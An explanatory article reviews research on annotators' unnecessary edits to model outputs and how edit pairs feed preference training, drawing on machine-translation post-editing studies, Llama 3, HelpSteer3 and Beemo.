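# Token edits and ownership effects when people revise model outputs for training data

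## How do human edits become training data?

Companies that develop large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use people's feedback on the models' answers for further training. Some people only judge the answers, for instance by picking the better of two. Others edit an answer to improve it, and the developer trains the model to write more like the edited version and less like the original.

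This works only if the edited version is better. Often it will be, because models make mistakes and people catch them. But someone asked to improve a text may change a few words even when the text was fine, because a change seems expected. People who have worked on a text may also rate it more highly than a stranger would. The evidence on these two possibilities comes from research on machine translation, psychological experiments on effort and ownership, and recent work on training models with edits.

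### Judgements, pairs and scores

Annotators are people paid to do this work, usually through an outside vendor. An annotator sees a prompt (a user's question or instruction) and one or more answers from a model. The task may be to rank the answers, rate each one, say from 1 to 5, or edit one of them. Developers mostly train on rankings and keep ratings as supplementary information, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

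When an annotator ranks two answers, the result is a preference pair: the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one. Both answers may be wrong, as Lambert points out, and the label records only which was better.

People can't judge every answer a model produces during training, so developers use the pairs to train a reward model. This second model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, which is higher for answers annotators would probably prefer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) divides the whole process, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), into four steps: annotators rank answers, the developer may combine the rankings of several annotators, the rankings are used to train the reward model, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the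 language model directly on the pairs.

The most common kind of reward model uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns the scores of two answers, s(A) and s(B), into the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability that the annotator chooses A is 1/1.37, or about 73%. Equal scores would give 50%, and a difference of 3 about 95%. In training, the developer adjusts the reward model so that the formula assigns high probability to the choices annotators made. The gap of 1 grows if the annotator chose A, but shrinks and may eventually reverse if the annotator chose B.

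In this basic form, the calculation uses only which response won. Annotators often also record how strongly they prefer it, but Lambert notes that developers have commonly reduced this to a win or loss before training the reward model. A pair in which the winning response corrects a dangerous error then gets the same label as a pair in which it replaces a word with a synonym.

### Three uses of one edit

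Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that a single edit supplies three kinds of training feedback that researchers had usually studied separately: a text to imitate, a preference and a cost.

An invented example shows all of them. A shop's records show that a late parcel will arrive on Thursday, and a model drafts a message to the customer. The annotator's guidelines are to correct errors and change nothing else.

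> **Draft:** Your order will arrive on Tuesday. We apologise for the delay.
>
> **Edited version:** Your order will arrive on Thursday. We are sorry for the delay.

The annotator has made two changes. The new day corrects a mistake. The new apology means what the old one meant.

If the developer trains the model further to imitate the edited version, the method is called supervised fine-tuning. It makes the model more likely to produce exactly that text in response to the same prompt. This training does not use the original draft. Every word of the edited version becomes a target, including "Thursday", "are sorry", and the words the annotator left unchanged.

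The developer can instead use the original and edited text, together called an edit pair, as a preference pair, with the edited version as the winner and the draft as the loser. One reason to prefer this use, according to Misra and colleagues, is that a user may repair a draft only partly, so the edited version can be better than the draft but still a poor example to copy. However, the label applies to the whole message, so it doesn't distinguish the corrected day, which was the change that mattered, from the reworded apology.

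The developer can instead treat the edit as a penalty and train the model to write drafts that people change less. The size of the change can be measured by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Counted in words, the distance here is 3, because the edit replaces "Tuesday" with "Thursday" and "apologise" with "are", and inserts "sorry". Misra and colleagues count sub-word units, the fragments of text that models process, so their figure would differ somewhat. They treat the distance as a measure of how deficient the draft was.

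A draft with a lower edit distance can still be the worse one. In the example, two of the three changes are to the apology and the third corrects the day. A draft with the right day and the word "apologise" would have needed two changes, while a draft with the annotator's preferred apology and the wrong day would have needed only one, even though it would misinform the customer.

### The editing step in Llama 3

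*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama Team, gives an unusually clear account of editing inside a large training programme. It describes one company's process in 2024, and current practice may differ. For each prompt, annotators received two responses, each from a different model. They chose the one they preferred and rated it as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better than the other.

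The next step was editing, which the team added "to encourage annotators to further improve the preferred response". Annotators could rewrite that response by hand or give the model feedback and have it revise the response. Only some prompts went through this step. For those, the team always ranked the three responses as edited > chosen > rejected and used the rankings to train the reward model.

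An annotator compared the two original responses and chose one, which placed it above the other in the ranking. The team ranked the edited version above the chosen response because the annotator had made the edits to improve it. The team does not describe any step in which someone compared the edited version with the response it came from.

The same gap affects the team's filter against uninformative pairs. The team kept samples in which the annotator rated the chosen response "significantly better" or "better" than the rejected one, and discarded samples with similar responses. But this rating didn't compare the chosen response with its edited version, so the filter as the team describes it would not catch an edit that changed only two words. The team also mentions quality analysis and human evaluation, which may have caught some of these edits.

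Comparing the edited version with the original would not have settled conclusively which was better. When CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, had all their annotators judge the same 100 items, agreement on the better response was 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many annotation responses are not real preferences at all. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Still, a comparison can favor the original, which is impossible under a rule that always ranks the edited version first.

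### Who supplies edits now

Outsiders can't easily tell how much the leading companies rely on paid editing in 2026. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and writes that no open model has come with both fully public human preference data and an account of how its developer collected them. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists its crowd workers' tasks as preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to make the model misbehave). Editing is not on the list, but one sentence in a system card is weak evidence that nobody does it. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, a disclosure under state law, refers only in general terms to information from users, human trainers and researchers. The law firm Goodwin (2026) examined both companies'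 disclosures under this law and found that neither identifies a specific dataset.

Published research describes paid editing in more detail. For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recruited more than 7,000 annotators, with separate groups to criticise responses and to edit them. For *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained reward models for writing quality on 1,282 machine-written paragraphs, each with an expert's edited version. In their preference pairs, they always inferred that the edited paragraph was better than the original, as in Llama 3.

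CH-Wang and colleagues had the model do the rewriting. Annotators highlighted passages they disliked and explained why, and the model then revised one passage at a time. The researchers treated each version as better than the one before, which gave them 1,303 pairs from 277 responses. Training on these pairs worked better than training on ordinary comparisons, but the researchers acknowledge that it is unclear whether every revision improves the text.

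Developers can also collect edits that people make for their own purposes. Someone who has a model draft an email and corrects it before sending produces an edit pair without meaning to create training data. Misra and colleagues consider such edits promising because they cost the developer nothing extra and because users have a stake in the result. It is reasonable to expect fewer changes made just to look diligent, since a user in a hurry gains little from them, but the edits can still reflect personal taste. The experiments by Misra and colleagues used simulated users.

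Software companies already collect this kind of data. Since April 24, 2026, GitHub has trained models on data from individual subscribers to its coding assistant, Copilot, unless they opt out. Business and enterprise plans are exempt. The data it may collect includes "outputs accepted or modified by you". *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the code-editor company Cursor, describes turning users' reactions to a coding model into reward signals and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. One measure of success is whether the model's changes stay in the user's code. This resembles edit cost, because both measures favor outputs that people leave alone.

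In medicine, a necessary edit can still be bad training data. Doctors increasingly use tools that draft consultation notes, which they correct before signing. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 consultations from one such product and estimated that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one addition that the model's inputs did not support. For example, a doctor may have added a laboratory result that the model never received. The edit is correct and the patient's record needs it, but a model trained to imitate it may learn to invent laboratory results.

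### Necessity, motive and ownership

An unnecessary edit is a change that the task and its guidelines did not call for, whatever the editor's motive. The apology added to the parcel message is unnecessary because the guidelines were to correct errors only. It might have been necessary if they had asked for a warm, conversational tone. A reader can judge this from the draft, the edited version, the guidelines and any source material. Two careful readers may disagree about a borderline case, but both can inspect the same material. Users' own edits are harder to judge because there are usually no guidelines and the user decides what the text is for.

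A token edit is an unnecessary edit that someone makes just to have changed something, for instance to show effort. ("Token" here means nominal, as in a token gesture, not the sub-word units that AI researchers call tokens.) Calling an edit a token edit is a claim about the editor's motive, which readers cannot determine from the text. Three annotators could submit identical messages after replacing "apologise" for different reasons: one because returning the sentence untouched felt like not doing the job, another because the word seemed stiff, and a third because they misread the guidelines.

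Jeong and colleagues faced this difficulty too. They defined their basic unit, the "atomic edit", as the smallest change attributable to a single intention of the clinician, and had a language model infer that intention from the notes before and after editing. This may be a workable way to sort thousands of edits, but the inferred reason for a change, however plausible, may not be the one the clinician had. Better evidence of motive has to come from outside the text, for example from interviews or experiments that vary what editors believe is expected of them.

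The ownership effect occurs when people value a thing more because they made it, worked on it or regard it as theirs. It can follow a necessary edit as easily as a token one, and it weakens the most obvious check on an edit pair, asking the editor whether the new version is better. An annotator who says yes may have noticed a real improvement, or may like the sentence more because they wrote part of it.

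## How many of the edits people make are unnecessary?

Researchers have counted unnecessary edits longest in machine translation, because many translators correct machine output for a living. In most of these counts, about a fifth to two fifths of the edits were unnecessary, even though most of the editors were told to leave acceptable wording alone. For one older type of translation system, the share was nearly two thirds. The editors also missed real errors, including more than half of them in the newest study.

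### Which edits count as necessary

When translators correct a machine translation, they call it post-editing. How much they should change depends on what the text is for. Light post-editing should make the text accurate and understandable, even if it reads stiffly, while full post-editing should make it good enough to publish.

Nitzke and Gros, in *Translation Revision and Post-editing*, give typical instructions for light and full post-editing. In light post-editing, editors may leave odd syntax and inexact terminology if the meaning is clear, and they should not rebuild a sentence just to make it flow better. In full post-editing, they must also correct the grammar, punctuation and key terms. In both, they should keep as much of the machine translation as possible.

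To count unnecessary edits, Koponen and Salmi (2017, *Post-editing quality*) judged whether each edited word was correct and whether the edit was necessary. An edit is correct if the new wording is grammatical and has the right meaning. It is necessary if the old wording was ungrammatical, inaccurate or impossible to understand. An edit can meet either criterion without the other, so there are four combinations.

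The editors corrected a Finnish translation of an English BBC web page that tells readers how to send in material. The page promises to publish people's names "unless you ask us not to", but one machine translation of this phrase meant "except if you ask us to be". The first and third examples are students' corrections of that phrase. The second comes from a larger study of the same text, *A product and process analysis of post-editor corrections* (Koponen, Salmi and Nikulin, 2019). The fourth is invented and in English.

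| Kind of edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and necessary | *olemaan* ("to be") | *olemaan julkaisematta* ("not to publish") |
| Correct but unnecessary | *miten* ("how") | *kuinka* ("how") |
| Necessary but incorrect | *pyydätte meitä olemaan* ("you ask us to be") | *pyydätte meitä käyttämättä* ("you ask us without using") |
| Unnecessary and incorrect | "your mobile phone number" | "your phone number" |

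The student who added "not to publish" also changed the word for "you ask" from the plural to the singular. Finnish has a separate form for each, but the plural is also the polite form, and either would work here. Koponen and Salmi counted such changes as unnecessary even when they made the text more consistent, because they had asked for light post-editing. They note that consistency would matter more in full post-editing.

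### Students editing Finnish

Koponen and Salmi analysed the work of five translation students who were told to use the machine translation as much as possible and to change sentence structure only if the meaning was wrong or unclear. The students edited 679 of 1,715 words. Of these edits, 235 were correct but unnecessary, which is the 34% given in the study's abstract. The 38% also cited is the same 235 as a share of the correct edits only. Another 36 edits were unnecessary and introduced an error, bringing the total of unnecessary edits to 271, or 40% of all edits.

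About 80% of changes to word order were unnecessary, as were 70% of deletions, but 84% of insertions were necessary. Finnish word order is fairly free, and most of the deletions removed pronouns that Finnish allows but doesn't require.

Koponen and colleagues extended the analysis to 33 students, including the original five. Each student edited output from three kinds of translation system: a rule-based one, which applies human-written grammar rules and dictionaries; a statistical one, which learns from how often words and phrases correspond in existing translations; and a neural one, which uses a neural network trained on such translations. The share of edits that were correct but unnecessary was 26% for the statistical system, 35% for the neural system and 61% for the rule-based system. Including unnecessary edits that introduced errors raises these shares to 29%, 37% and 64%.

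Pronouns explain much of the high figure for the rule-based system. It had translated every "you" as a plural and included a subject pronoun in all 31 places where the English had one. Many students switched to the singular or deleted the pronoun. These changes weren't needed for meaning or grammar, but they may have made the text read better. Koponen and colleagues suggest that when nearly everyone makes the same unnecessary change, the original may have been stilted. All three systems had used *miten*, but only one of the 33 students changed it to *kuinka*.

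As with the parcel message, edit distance would be a poor guide to quality. It would rank the rule-based system's output last, although that output contained the fewest errors. Students made the most edits to it, equal to about 45% of the words in the edited versions, compared with 42 or 43% for the neural and statistical systems. But necessary edits came to only about 16% of the words, compared with 27% for the neural system and 30% for the statistical one.

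### Do experienced translators overcorrect more?

Students might make unnecessary edits because they are still learning. The studies that include professionals give little support to that idea.

The doctoral thesis *Translating the post-editor* (de Almeida, 2013) analysed 18 editors whose translation experience ranged from none to 30 years. Eight worked into French and ten into Brazilian Portuguese. They corrected about 1,000 words of software documentation translated by a statistical system. Their instructions explicitly ruled out preferential changes, such as replacing a correct word with a synonym. De Almeida classed a change as preferential if the sentence would have been grammatical, intelligible and accurate without it, regardless of why the editor made it.

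Preferential changes made up 24.56% of the items recorded for French and 15.59% for Portuguese. Those items include errors that the editors failed to correct. Without these missed errors, preferential changes were about 28% of the French edits and 18% of the Portuguese ones. Nitzke and Gros report from the same data that an editor made an unnecessary change every 22 words on average.

De Almeida found no clear link between experience and performance. The two editors who made the most preferential changes (95 and 64) had worked as translators for four and eleven years respectively, while the one with 30 years' experience made 27.

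In *Investigating post-editing*, Stasimioti and Sosoni (2021) compared ten experienced translators with ten novices, who had at most three years' experience. Both groups corrected two short texts that Google Translate's neural system had translated from English into Greek. The task was full post-editing, but the guidelines ruled out stylistic changes. Harmless but unnecessary edits affected 5.69% of words in the experienced group and 3.05% in the novice group. Stasimioti and Sosoni conclude that experienced translators tend to overcorrect.

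The experienced translators, however, also made more of the edits that the text needed, changing 17.65% of words against the novices' 11.09%. Unnecessary edits made up about 28% of all the experienced translators' edits and 29% of the novices'. Without the unnecessary edits that introduced an error, the shares were 21% and 15%. So experienced translators probably make more unnecessary edits per page, but there is only weak evidence that a larger share of their edits is unnecessary.

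People also change text that needs no change. Nitzke and Gros describe an experiment by Mellinger and Shreve (2016) with translation memory, software that stores old translations and suggests them for similar sentences. Nine participants saw some stored translations that fitted the new sentence exactly and others that fitted only roughly. They were told to leave a sentence alone if they felt it didn't need changing. They changed 60% of the exact matches that required no edits, and only 74% of the rough matches, all of which needed work.

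### Editing a more fluent translation

All of those translations came from older technology. In *BlAInded by Fluency*, Scourneau and De Faria Pires (2026) used GPT-5.0, a large language model, to translate a British newspaper editorial into French twice. The first prompt asked only for a translation, while the second asked for varied vocabulary and sentence structure and for natural French that didn't copy English constructions. Twelve master's students then did full post-editing, six on each version, without knowing where the translations came from.

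The students made about 210 to 220 edits to the literal version and 125 to 135 to the more idiomatic one, depending on which of the two annotators was counting. These counts exclude errors that the students missed. The literal version had more errors to correct, 31 against 24, which explains part of the difference.

Fewer edits did not mean a better final text. Students missed 49.2% of the errors in the literal version and 70.8% in the idiomatic one. One English sentence described a war that had "horrified European populations". The idiomatic translation said that the war had deeply shocked *les opinions publiques* (public opinion), leaving out "European", and three of the six students did not restore it. Scourneau and De Faria Pires suspect that the students trusted the text because it read well, though with six people in each group they can't rule out that one group was less attentive.

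One annotator found 83 unnecessary edits and the other found 88, about a quarter of the edits made. They disagreed on which version had more. The first counted 37 in the literal version and 46 in the idiomatic one, while the second counted 57 and 31. The study therefore shows that fluency affected how many errors students missed, but it does not show whether fluency led to more or fewer unnecessary edits.

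Its definition of "unnecessary" is also narrower than the one in the Finnish studies. Each annotator put between 70 and 80 edits in a separate category for changes that improved the text without correcting an error. That category is reasonable for full post-editing, where style is part of the job. Under the Finnish scheme, where the only test is whether the original was acceptable, these edits would also have counted as unnecessary, bringing the total to 45 to 48%.

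### Unnecessary edits and missed errors

An editor can make many changes without finding the errors. The next table shows both rates, calculated from the counts in each study. The last column is the share of needed corrections that editors did not attempt.

| Study | Editors and text | Unnecessary, of edits made | Missed, of corrections needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koponen and Salmi | 5 students, Finnish, mixed systems | 40% | 8% |
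| Koponen and colleagues | 33 students, Finnish, rule-based | 64% | 10% |
| | Same students, statistical | 29% | 5% |
| | Same students, neural | 37% | 4% |
| de Almeida | 8 editors, French, statistical | 28% | 15% |
| | 10 editors, Portuguese, statistical | 18% | 19% |
| Stasimioti and Sosoni | 10 experienced translators, Greek, neural | 28% | 28% |
| | 10 novices, Greek, neural | 29% | 46% |
| Scourneau and De Faria Pires | 6 students, French, GPT-5.0, literal | 18–26% | 49% |
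| | 6 students, French, GPT-5.0, idiomatic | 25–35% | 71% |

The rows are only roughly comparable. The Finnish and Greek studies counted single words, while de Almeida counted changes that could span several words. For de Almeida and for Scourneau and De Faria Pires, the third column also omits unnecessary edits that introduced an error. Even so, the share of missed errors varies far more than the share of unnecessary edits, and a low figure in one column does not correspond to a low figure in the other.

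Individual editors also differ widely. One of de Almeida's Portuguese editors made only 9 preferential changes but left 60 errors uncorrected, while another made 64 and left 14. Across the ten Portuguese editors, those who made fewer preferential changes tended somewhat to leave more errors, but the eight French editors showed no such tendency. Some editors did badly on both counts. One Portuguese editor made 58 preferential changes and left 53 errors, and one French editor made 54 and left 49.

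In the Finnish pilot, the student who edited least had the highest proportion of edits that were both correct and necessary, at 64%. But that student also accounted for more than half of the errors that the five students missed. A developer that selected annotators only for making few unnecessary changes could end up with people who overlook mistakes.

### Doctors' edits to drafted notes

Researchers have also studied doctors' corrections to AI-drafted consultation notes, usually to find out what kind of content doctors change. Jeong and colleagues describe earlier work, including studies by Cho and colleagues and by Guo and colleagues (both 2026), that counts edits by medical specialty and type of visit and sorts them by subject, such as medication, diagnosis or social history. Sorting edits by subject does not give a rate of unnecessary edits, because a change to the medication line may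 correct a dose or merely abbreviate a drug's name.

Jeong and colleagues draw a more useful distinction between clinical edits, which change the medical content, and non-clinical edits, which change only format, organisation or style, such as turning a paragraph into bullet points. They separately ask whether an edit reflects what doctors in general would want or one doctor's habits. The answers are often related, but a doctor who shortens a note or words a diagnosis more confidently may be following a personal style even though the edit is clinical.

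Non-clinical edits can still be necessary. For example, the order of problems in a note can affect how quickly a colleague finds the urgent one. Unlike the translators, doctors also aren't instructed to keep as much of the draft as possible.

*Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts*, a 2026 study of such drafts and the final notes, found that doctors mostly deleted, merged and reframed material, and added clinical terms only selectively. Everyday and medical vocabulary both became less dense, which suggests that the drafts were too wordy. A small group of doctors changed very little, while another group edited heavily. Deletions that tighten a wordy note are probably more useful than most of the Finnish students' deletions, so a rate of unnecessary edits from translation can't simply be applied to medicine.

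### Do the figures apply to chatbot answers?

The percentages in the table come from 83 editors, more than half of them students, working on a few short texts. The two Finnish studies used the same 385-word web page. The results show that unnecessary edits are common even among trained people with clear instructions, but they cover too few editors and texts to predict the rate for a new task.

Judgments about which edits are necessary are another source of uncertainty. In the larger Finnish study, pairs of raters agreed on whether an edit was necessary about 90% of the time, after drawing up a shared list of acceptable solutions. The share of unnecessary edits could have varied by up to ten percentage points depending on how they settled the remaining disputes. Other studies had less checking. Stasimioti and Sosoni relied on one annotator, and de Almeida classified the changes alone, and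 two other professionals checked about 5% of the segments.

Better models could raise the share of unnecessary edits even if editors don't change their behavior. Suppose an editor corrects 30 errors in a text and makes 10 unnecessary changes, so a quarter of the edits are unnecessary. If a better model leaves only 5 errors and the editor still makes 10 unnecessary changes, the share rises to two thirds. The experiment with exact matches shows that people keep changing text that needs no changes. But the number of unnecessary changes may also fall as the text improves. The two annotators' counts for GPT-5.0 conflict, so they don't settle whether it does.

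The task also differs from translation, where the translator can check each sentence against a source text. Someone editing a chatbot's answer often has no such reference and may have been told to improve the answer, as Meta's annotators were for Llama 3, so more changes are legitimate.

These percentages are shares of edits, but developers train on pairs of whole texts, so 35% of edits being unnecessary does not mean that 35% of edit pairs have the wrong label. The Finnish student who restored "not to publish" and also made "you" singular still produced a better sentence, although the second change was unnecessary. Most unnecessary edits were also harmless, since only 148 of the 2,317 that Koponen and colleagues counted introduced an error. For preference data, the number of pairs with no necessary correction matters more, and it cannot be calculated from counts of individual words.

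## Why do people make unnecessary edits?

People may make unnecessary edits to show whoever checks their work that they did something, or because a small change is the least work that will be accepted. They may also be following instructions that imply the text has a fault, or they may just prefer their own wording.

Several of these explanations can apply at once. Replacing one word is quick and visible, so it suits both an editor who wants to finish early and one who wants to look diligent. But each explanation predicts a different pattern of edits.

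| Explanation | When unnecessary edits should be most common | Typical edit |
|---|---|---|
| Showing effort | Someone will check the changes, and an unchanged text could look like unfinished work | A visible change anywhere, even in a text without errors |
| Saving effort | A thorough correction takes much longer than a superficial one and earns no more | A deletion or one-word swap, with the hard errors left in place |
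| Following instructions | The task, a quota or a highlighted passage implies that something is wrong | A change where the editor expected a fault |
| Personal taste | The text differs from what the editor would have written | The same kind of change in text after text by the same editor |

### Workers who do too little or too much

*Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2010) describes a word-processing tool that sent people's writing to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The workers shortened or proofread it for a few cents per task. After dealing with more than 10,000 workers, the researchers identified two extremes. The "Lazy Turker" does as little as possible to get paid, while the "Eager Beaver" does more than the task requires and makes extra work for the user.

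One Lazy Turker received an error-filled paragraph about the novel *Of Mice and Men* and added a single letter, to correct the spelling of "comradeship", the only word that a web browser would have underlined. An Eager Beaver, asked to reword a phrase in the same paragraph, put ten adjectives before the word "theme", beginning with "principal, significant, primary", and made the sentence ungrammatical.

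Bernstein and colleagues think both kinds of worker were looking for a clear way to show they had completed the task. If so, workers trying to show effort and workers trying to save it can behave the same way. The spelling correction was necessary, so it wasn't a token edit, but if no word had been underlined, a worker with the same approach might have made a harmless change instead.

This explanation is the researchers' interpretation of what workers submitted. They did not test it by varying whether anyone would check the work. They found that 37 of 126 suggestions for shortening a text were ungrammatical, as were 28 of 62 suggested corrections in the proofreading test, but these counts measure quality and are weak evidence of motive.

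Some translators suspect their colleagues of the same thing. In a 2025 discussion on the translators' forum ProZ, *When revising a text, do you feel pressured to change it*, a translator in Germany complained about reviewers who make "as many useless, preferential changes as possible only to justify their existence". Another was baffled and asked who would be applying the pressure. These comments show that the explanation is familiar in the profession, but they don't show how often it is true.

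No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether people make unnecessary edits to show effort. In a simple test, researchers could give two randomly chosen groups of editors the same texts, some of them already correct, and tell only one group that a supervisor would see every change. If that group changed more of the correct texts, the wish to show effort would be a good explanation.

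Mellinger and Shreve's experiment with stored translations is partly relevant because participants often changed sentences they were free to leave alone. But they may have wanted to show effort, preferred their own wording, or assumed that a sentence in an editing task probably needed editing.

### Bad edits in HelpSteer3

The most detailed account of editors saving effort comes from HelpSteer3, a dataset that Wang and colleagues built at Nvidia. Three to five people first each wrote 2 to 10 sentences of feedback on a response, starting with a verdict that ranged from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". The researchers kept the feedback from the three people whose verdicts agreed most, because outliers tended to be mistaken.

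They then removed responses that most annotators had called perfectly helpful, because an editor could not meaningfully improve them, and responses that most had called not helpful, because an editor would have had to rewrite them completely. A separate group of editors revised the rest according to the feedback and summarized their changes.

Early on, many editors ignored the feedback and changed what they thought needed changing. When the researchers inspected a sample of these disagreements, they found that the people who wrote the feedback were right much more often than the editors. The researchers think this was probably because editors had an incentive not to notice serious problems. An editor who agrees that half the answer is wrong has to rewrite half the answer, while the person who wrote the feedback only has to point out the problem.

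Annotators later redid many of these tasks. This gave Wang and colleagues 3,274 responses with both a "bad" edit, which departed from the feedback, and a "good" one, which followed it. The original responses averaged 1,717 characters. Bad edits shortened them by 122 characters on average, while good edits lengthened them by 33. In science and engineering tasks, bad edits removed 217 characters and good edits removed 5. Wang and colleagues point out that deleting text is easier than writing it.

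The difference in length fits their explanation, but it would also appear if editors had ignored the feedback for other reasons. Some of the feedback asked for missing content. An editor who disagreed with such a request, or didn't read it, would produce a shorter answer than one who followed it, even if they weren't trying to save time. The changes in length also varied widely. For bad edits, the standard deviation was about 800 characters, more than six times the average change.

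Wang and colleagues' example of a bad edit looks more like the work of an Eager Beaver than an attempt to save effort, because the editor did more than the feedback called for. A user had typed only "Tourism marriage", and the model explained destination weddings in eight numbered points. One annotator found the point about "unique experiences" too generic. The good edit removed that point and left the other seven unchanged. The bad edit removed it too, but also deleted a point about the local economy, changed "other regulations" to "other complex regulations" and added nearly 80 words, mostly about the paperwork for marrying abroad, even though the answer already had a point about legal requirements.

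The feedback may also have been right more often for other reasons. An editor who disagreed with it was usually one person against two or three who had reached similar verdicts, and several people who agree are more likely to be right than one who doesn't. In the general tasks, the people who wrote feedback were also more often in the United States than the editors were (about 57% against 40%) and less often in Mexico (3% against 44%). The two groups may therefore have differed in training, experience or pay, as well as in how much a serious problem would burden them.

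Editors also wrote a lot in some tasks. In the finished dataset, they lengthened answers to coding questions by an average of 782 characters, probably by adding comments, explanations and code for unusual cases. So saving effort plausibly explains some of the bad edits, particularly those that left out difficult additions, but it can't fully explain how these editors worked.

### Separating the search for faults from the repair

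Even if the motive is uncertain, it makes sense to have one group find the problems and another fix them. Someone who does both creates more work for themselves with every problem they find, which gives them a reason to overlook the difficult ones. Dividing the work removes that reason and lets the researchers check whether the editor dealt with the problems the first group found.

Bernstein and colleagues had used the same idea fifteen years earlier. In their system, about ten workers each marked at least one passage that needed attention. If at least 20% of them marked the same passage, three to five other workers rewrote it. These workers could edit only the sentences containing the passage, which kept the Lazy Turker from choosing an easier error elsewhere and the Eager Beaver from rewriting the whole paragraph. A third group voted on the rewrites.

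However, this division may make the editor feel obliged to act on a weak criticism, because the text now comes with a statement of what is wrong with it. Of the three annotators whose feedback on the wedding answer counted, one called it perfectly helpful and another gave only praise. The good edit still removed the point that the third had found generic, though some readers might have wanted it kept.

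Wang and colleagues found no case of a human editor returning a response unchanged, although a model trained on the edits often left responses unchanged. The editors' behavior is unsurprising because every response came with criticism and the researchers had already removed the best ones. It doesn't show that the editors would have changed those responses without being told what was wrong.

### Quotas

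A quota for changes implies even more strongly that a text needs work. *Beemo* (Artemova, Lucas and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset for testing whether software can recognise machine-written text after someone has edited it. Twenty-five experienced editors revised responses from ten language models to remove errors and make the text sound more human. Their instructions were to change 20 to 40% of each response.

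Editors could press "Already perfect" if a response needed no edits, or "Too bad" if it needed too many. The guidelines said that the 20 to 40% range was not strict. Pay averaged $20 an hour, and two lead editors checked every submission.

On average, the editors changed about 70% of a response, which a quota that stops at 40% can hardly explain. Some editors reported that the range was hard to keep to, and that rewriting a whole section could work better than repairing parts of it, especially in summaries and creative writing. The instructions also encouraged many changes, including adding "a personal touch" to text that seemed too generic. So an unknown part of the 70% was necessary for the task.

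Artemova and colleagues also had two language models edit the responses. Two of their three prompts set an upper limit of 40% on changes, and one of those also set a minimum of 20%. GPT-4o changed about 60% on average and Llama 3.1 about 80%. The models had no supervisor or hourly pay, so going far over the limit does not by itself show that an editor wants to look busy. Part of the excess may come from how the researchers calculated the percentage, because software that compares two texts can count a reorganised paragraph as mostly new.

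The lower limit is a bigger concern for training data. One response in the dataset listed the four colors in the electronic game Simon as red, blue, orange and green. Orange should have been yellow. Correcting the answer required changing only one word out of 14, or about 7%. An editor who took the range literally would have had to change at least two more. The actual editor corrected the color, reworded the rest of the sentence and added a sentence about how to play, although the user had asked only for the colors.

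We don't know whether the quota caused any of this, because every editor had the same range and there is no group without a quota to compare them with. Artemova and colleagues also discarded the skipped responses. Without knowing how often editors pressed "Already perfect", we can't tell whether the button relieved the pressure to change something. The project does show that a recommended maximum may not keep edits small, but it leaves the effect of a minimum unknown.

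### What editors believe about the text

Experiments that change what editors believe or see give better evidence of cause and effect. In a 2020 study, Daems and Macken asked professional translators either to revise a human translation or to correct a machine translation, but gave some of them the other kind of text without telling them. According to the summary in *Does the perceived source of a translation (NMT vs. HT) impact student revision quality?* (Li and Daems, 2025), translators made the most changes to machine translations that they believed were human, and these texts also improved the most.

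Translators edited more when the text was labelled as human work, even though people who think a machine wrote something have reason to look for mistakes. This may be because they have learned to keep as much machine output as they can, while they expect more of a human colleague. Many of the additional changes were probably useful, since the most heavily edited texts also improved the most, but the summary doesn't separate the necessary changes from the unnecessary ones.

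Li and Daems tried to extend this to 16 students who translated between Chinese and English. Each student revised one human and one machine translation and guessed which was which. The researchers scored each revision as the number of errors corrected minus the number introduced, divided by the number present at the start. Serious errors counted double.

Students who thought a person had translated the news article scored higher, whether a person or a machine had actually translated it. This is much weaker evidence than Daems and Macken's. The students' beliefs weren't randomly assigned, so a more perceptive student might both guess differently and revise better. The groups were also tiny. Only one of the eight students with the machine-translated news article thought a person had translated it, so the score for that combination comes from one student.

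### Highlighted passages

Highlighting a passage also suggests that it contains a mistake. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 42 professional translators working from English into Italian or Dutch. Six prepared the material by correcting the machine translations, and 12 judged quality at the end. In the main task, the other 24 each corrected the same 64 documents for their language, a mix of social media posts and medical abstracts.

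The researchers divided these 24 translators into four groups. The first saw no highlights. The second saw highlights where at least two of the three earlier translators had made a change. The third saw highlights chosen by a model trained to find translation errors, and the fourth saw highlights on words for which the translation system's uncertainty was high. The table shows how much of the text each group changed.

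| Highlights | Into Italian | Into Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 14% |
| Passages that earlier translators had changed | 12% | 10% |
| Passages chosen by an error-detection model | 16% | 9% |
| Passages where the translation system was uncertain | 13% | 11% |

The Italian translators changed more than twice as much with highlights as without them, while the Dutch translators changed less. Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural differences may play a part. The difference could also be due to chance, because each group had only three translators per language. Three unusually cautious people in the Italian group without highlights could explain much of it.

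The researchers then compared these edits with those of translators who saw the same passages without highlights. Where the translation system had been uncertain, Italian translators who saw the highlights changed 25% of the highlighted text, while those who did not see them changed 11%. For Dutch, the figures were 20% and 22%. The highlights seem to have led the Italian translators to make changes they would not otherwise have made, but had no such effect on the Dutch translators.

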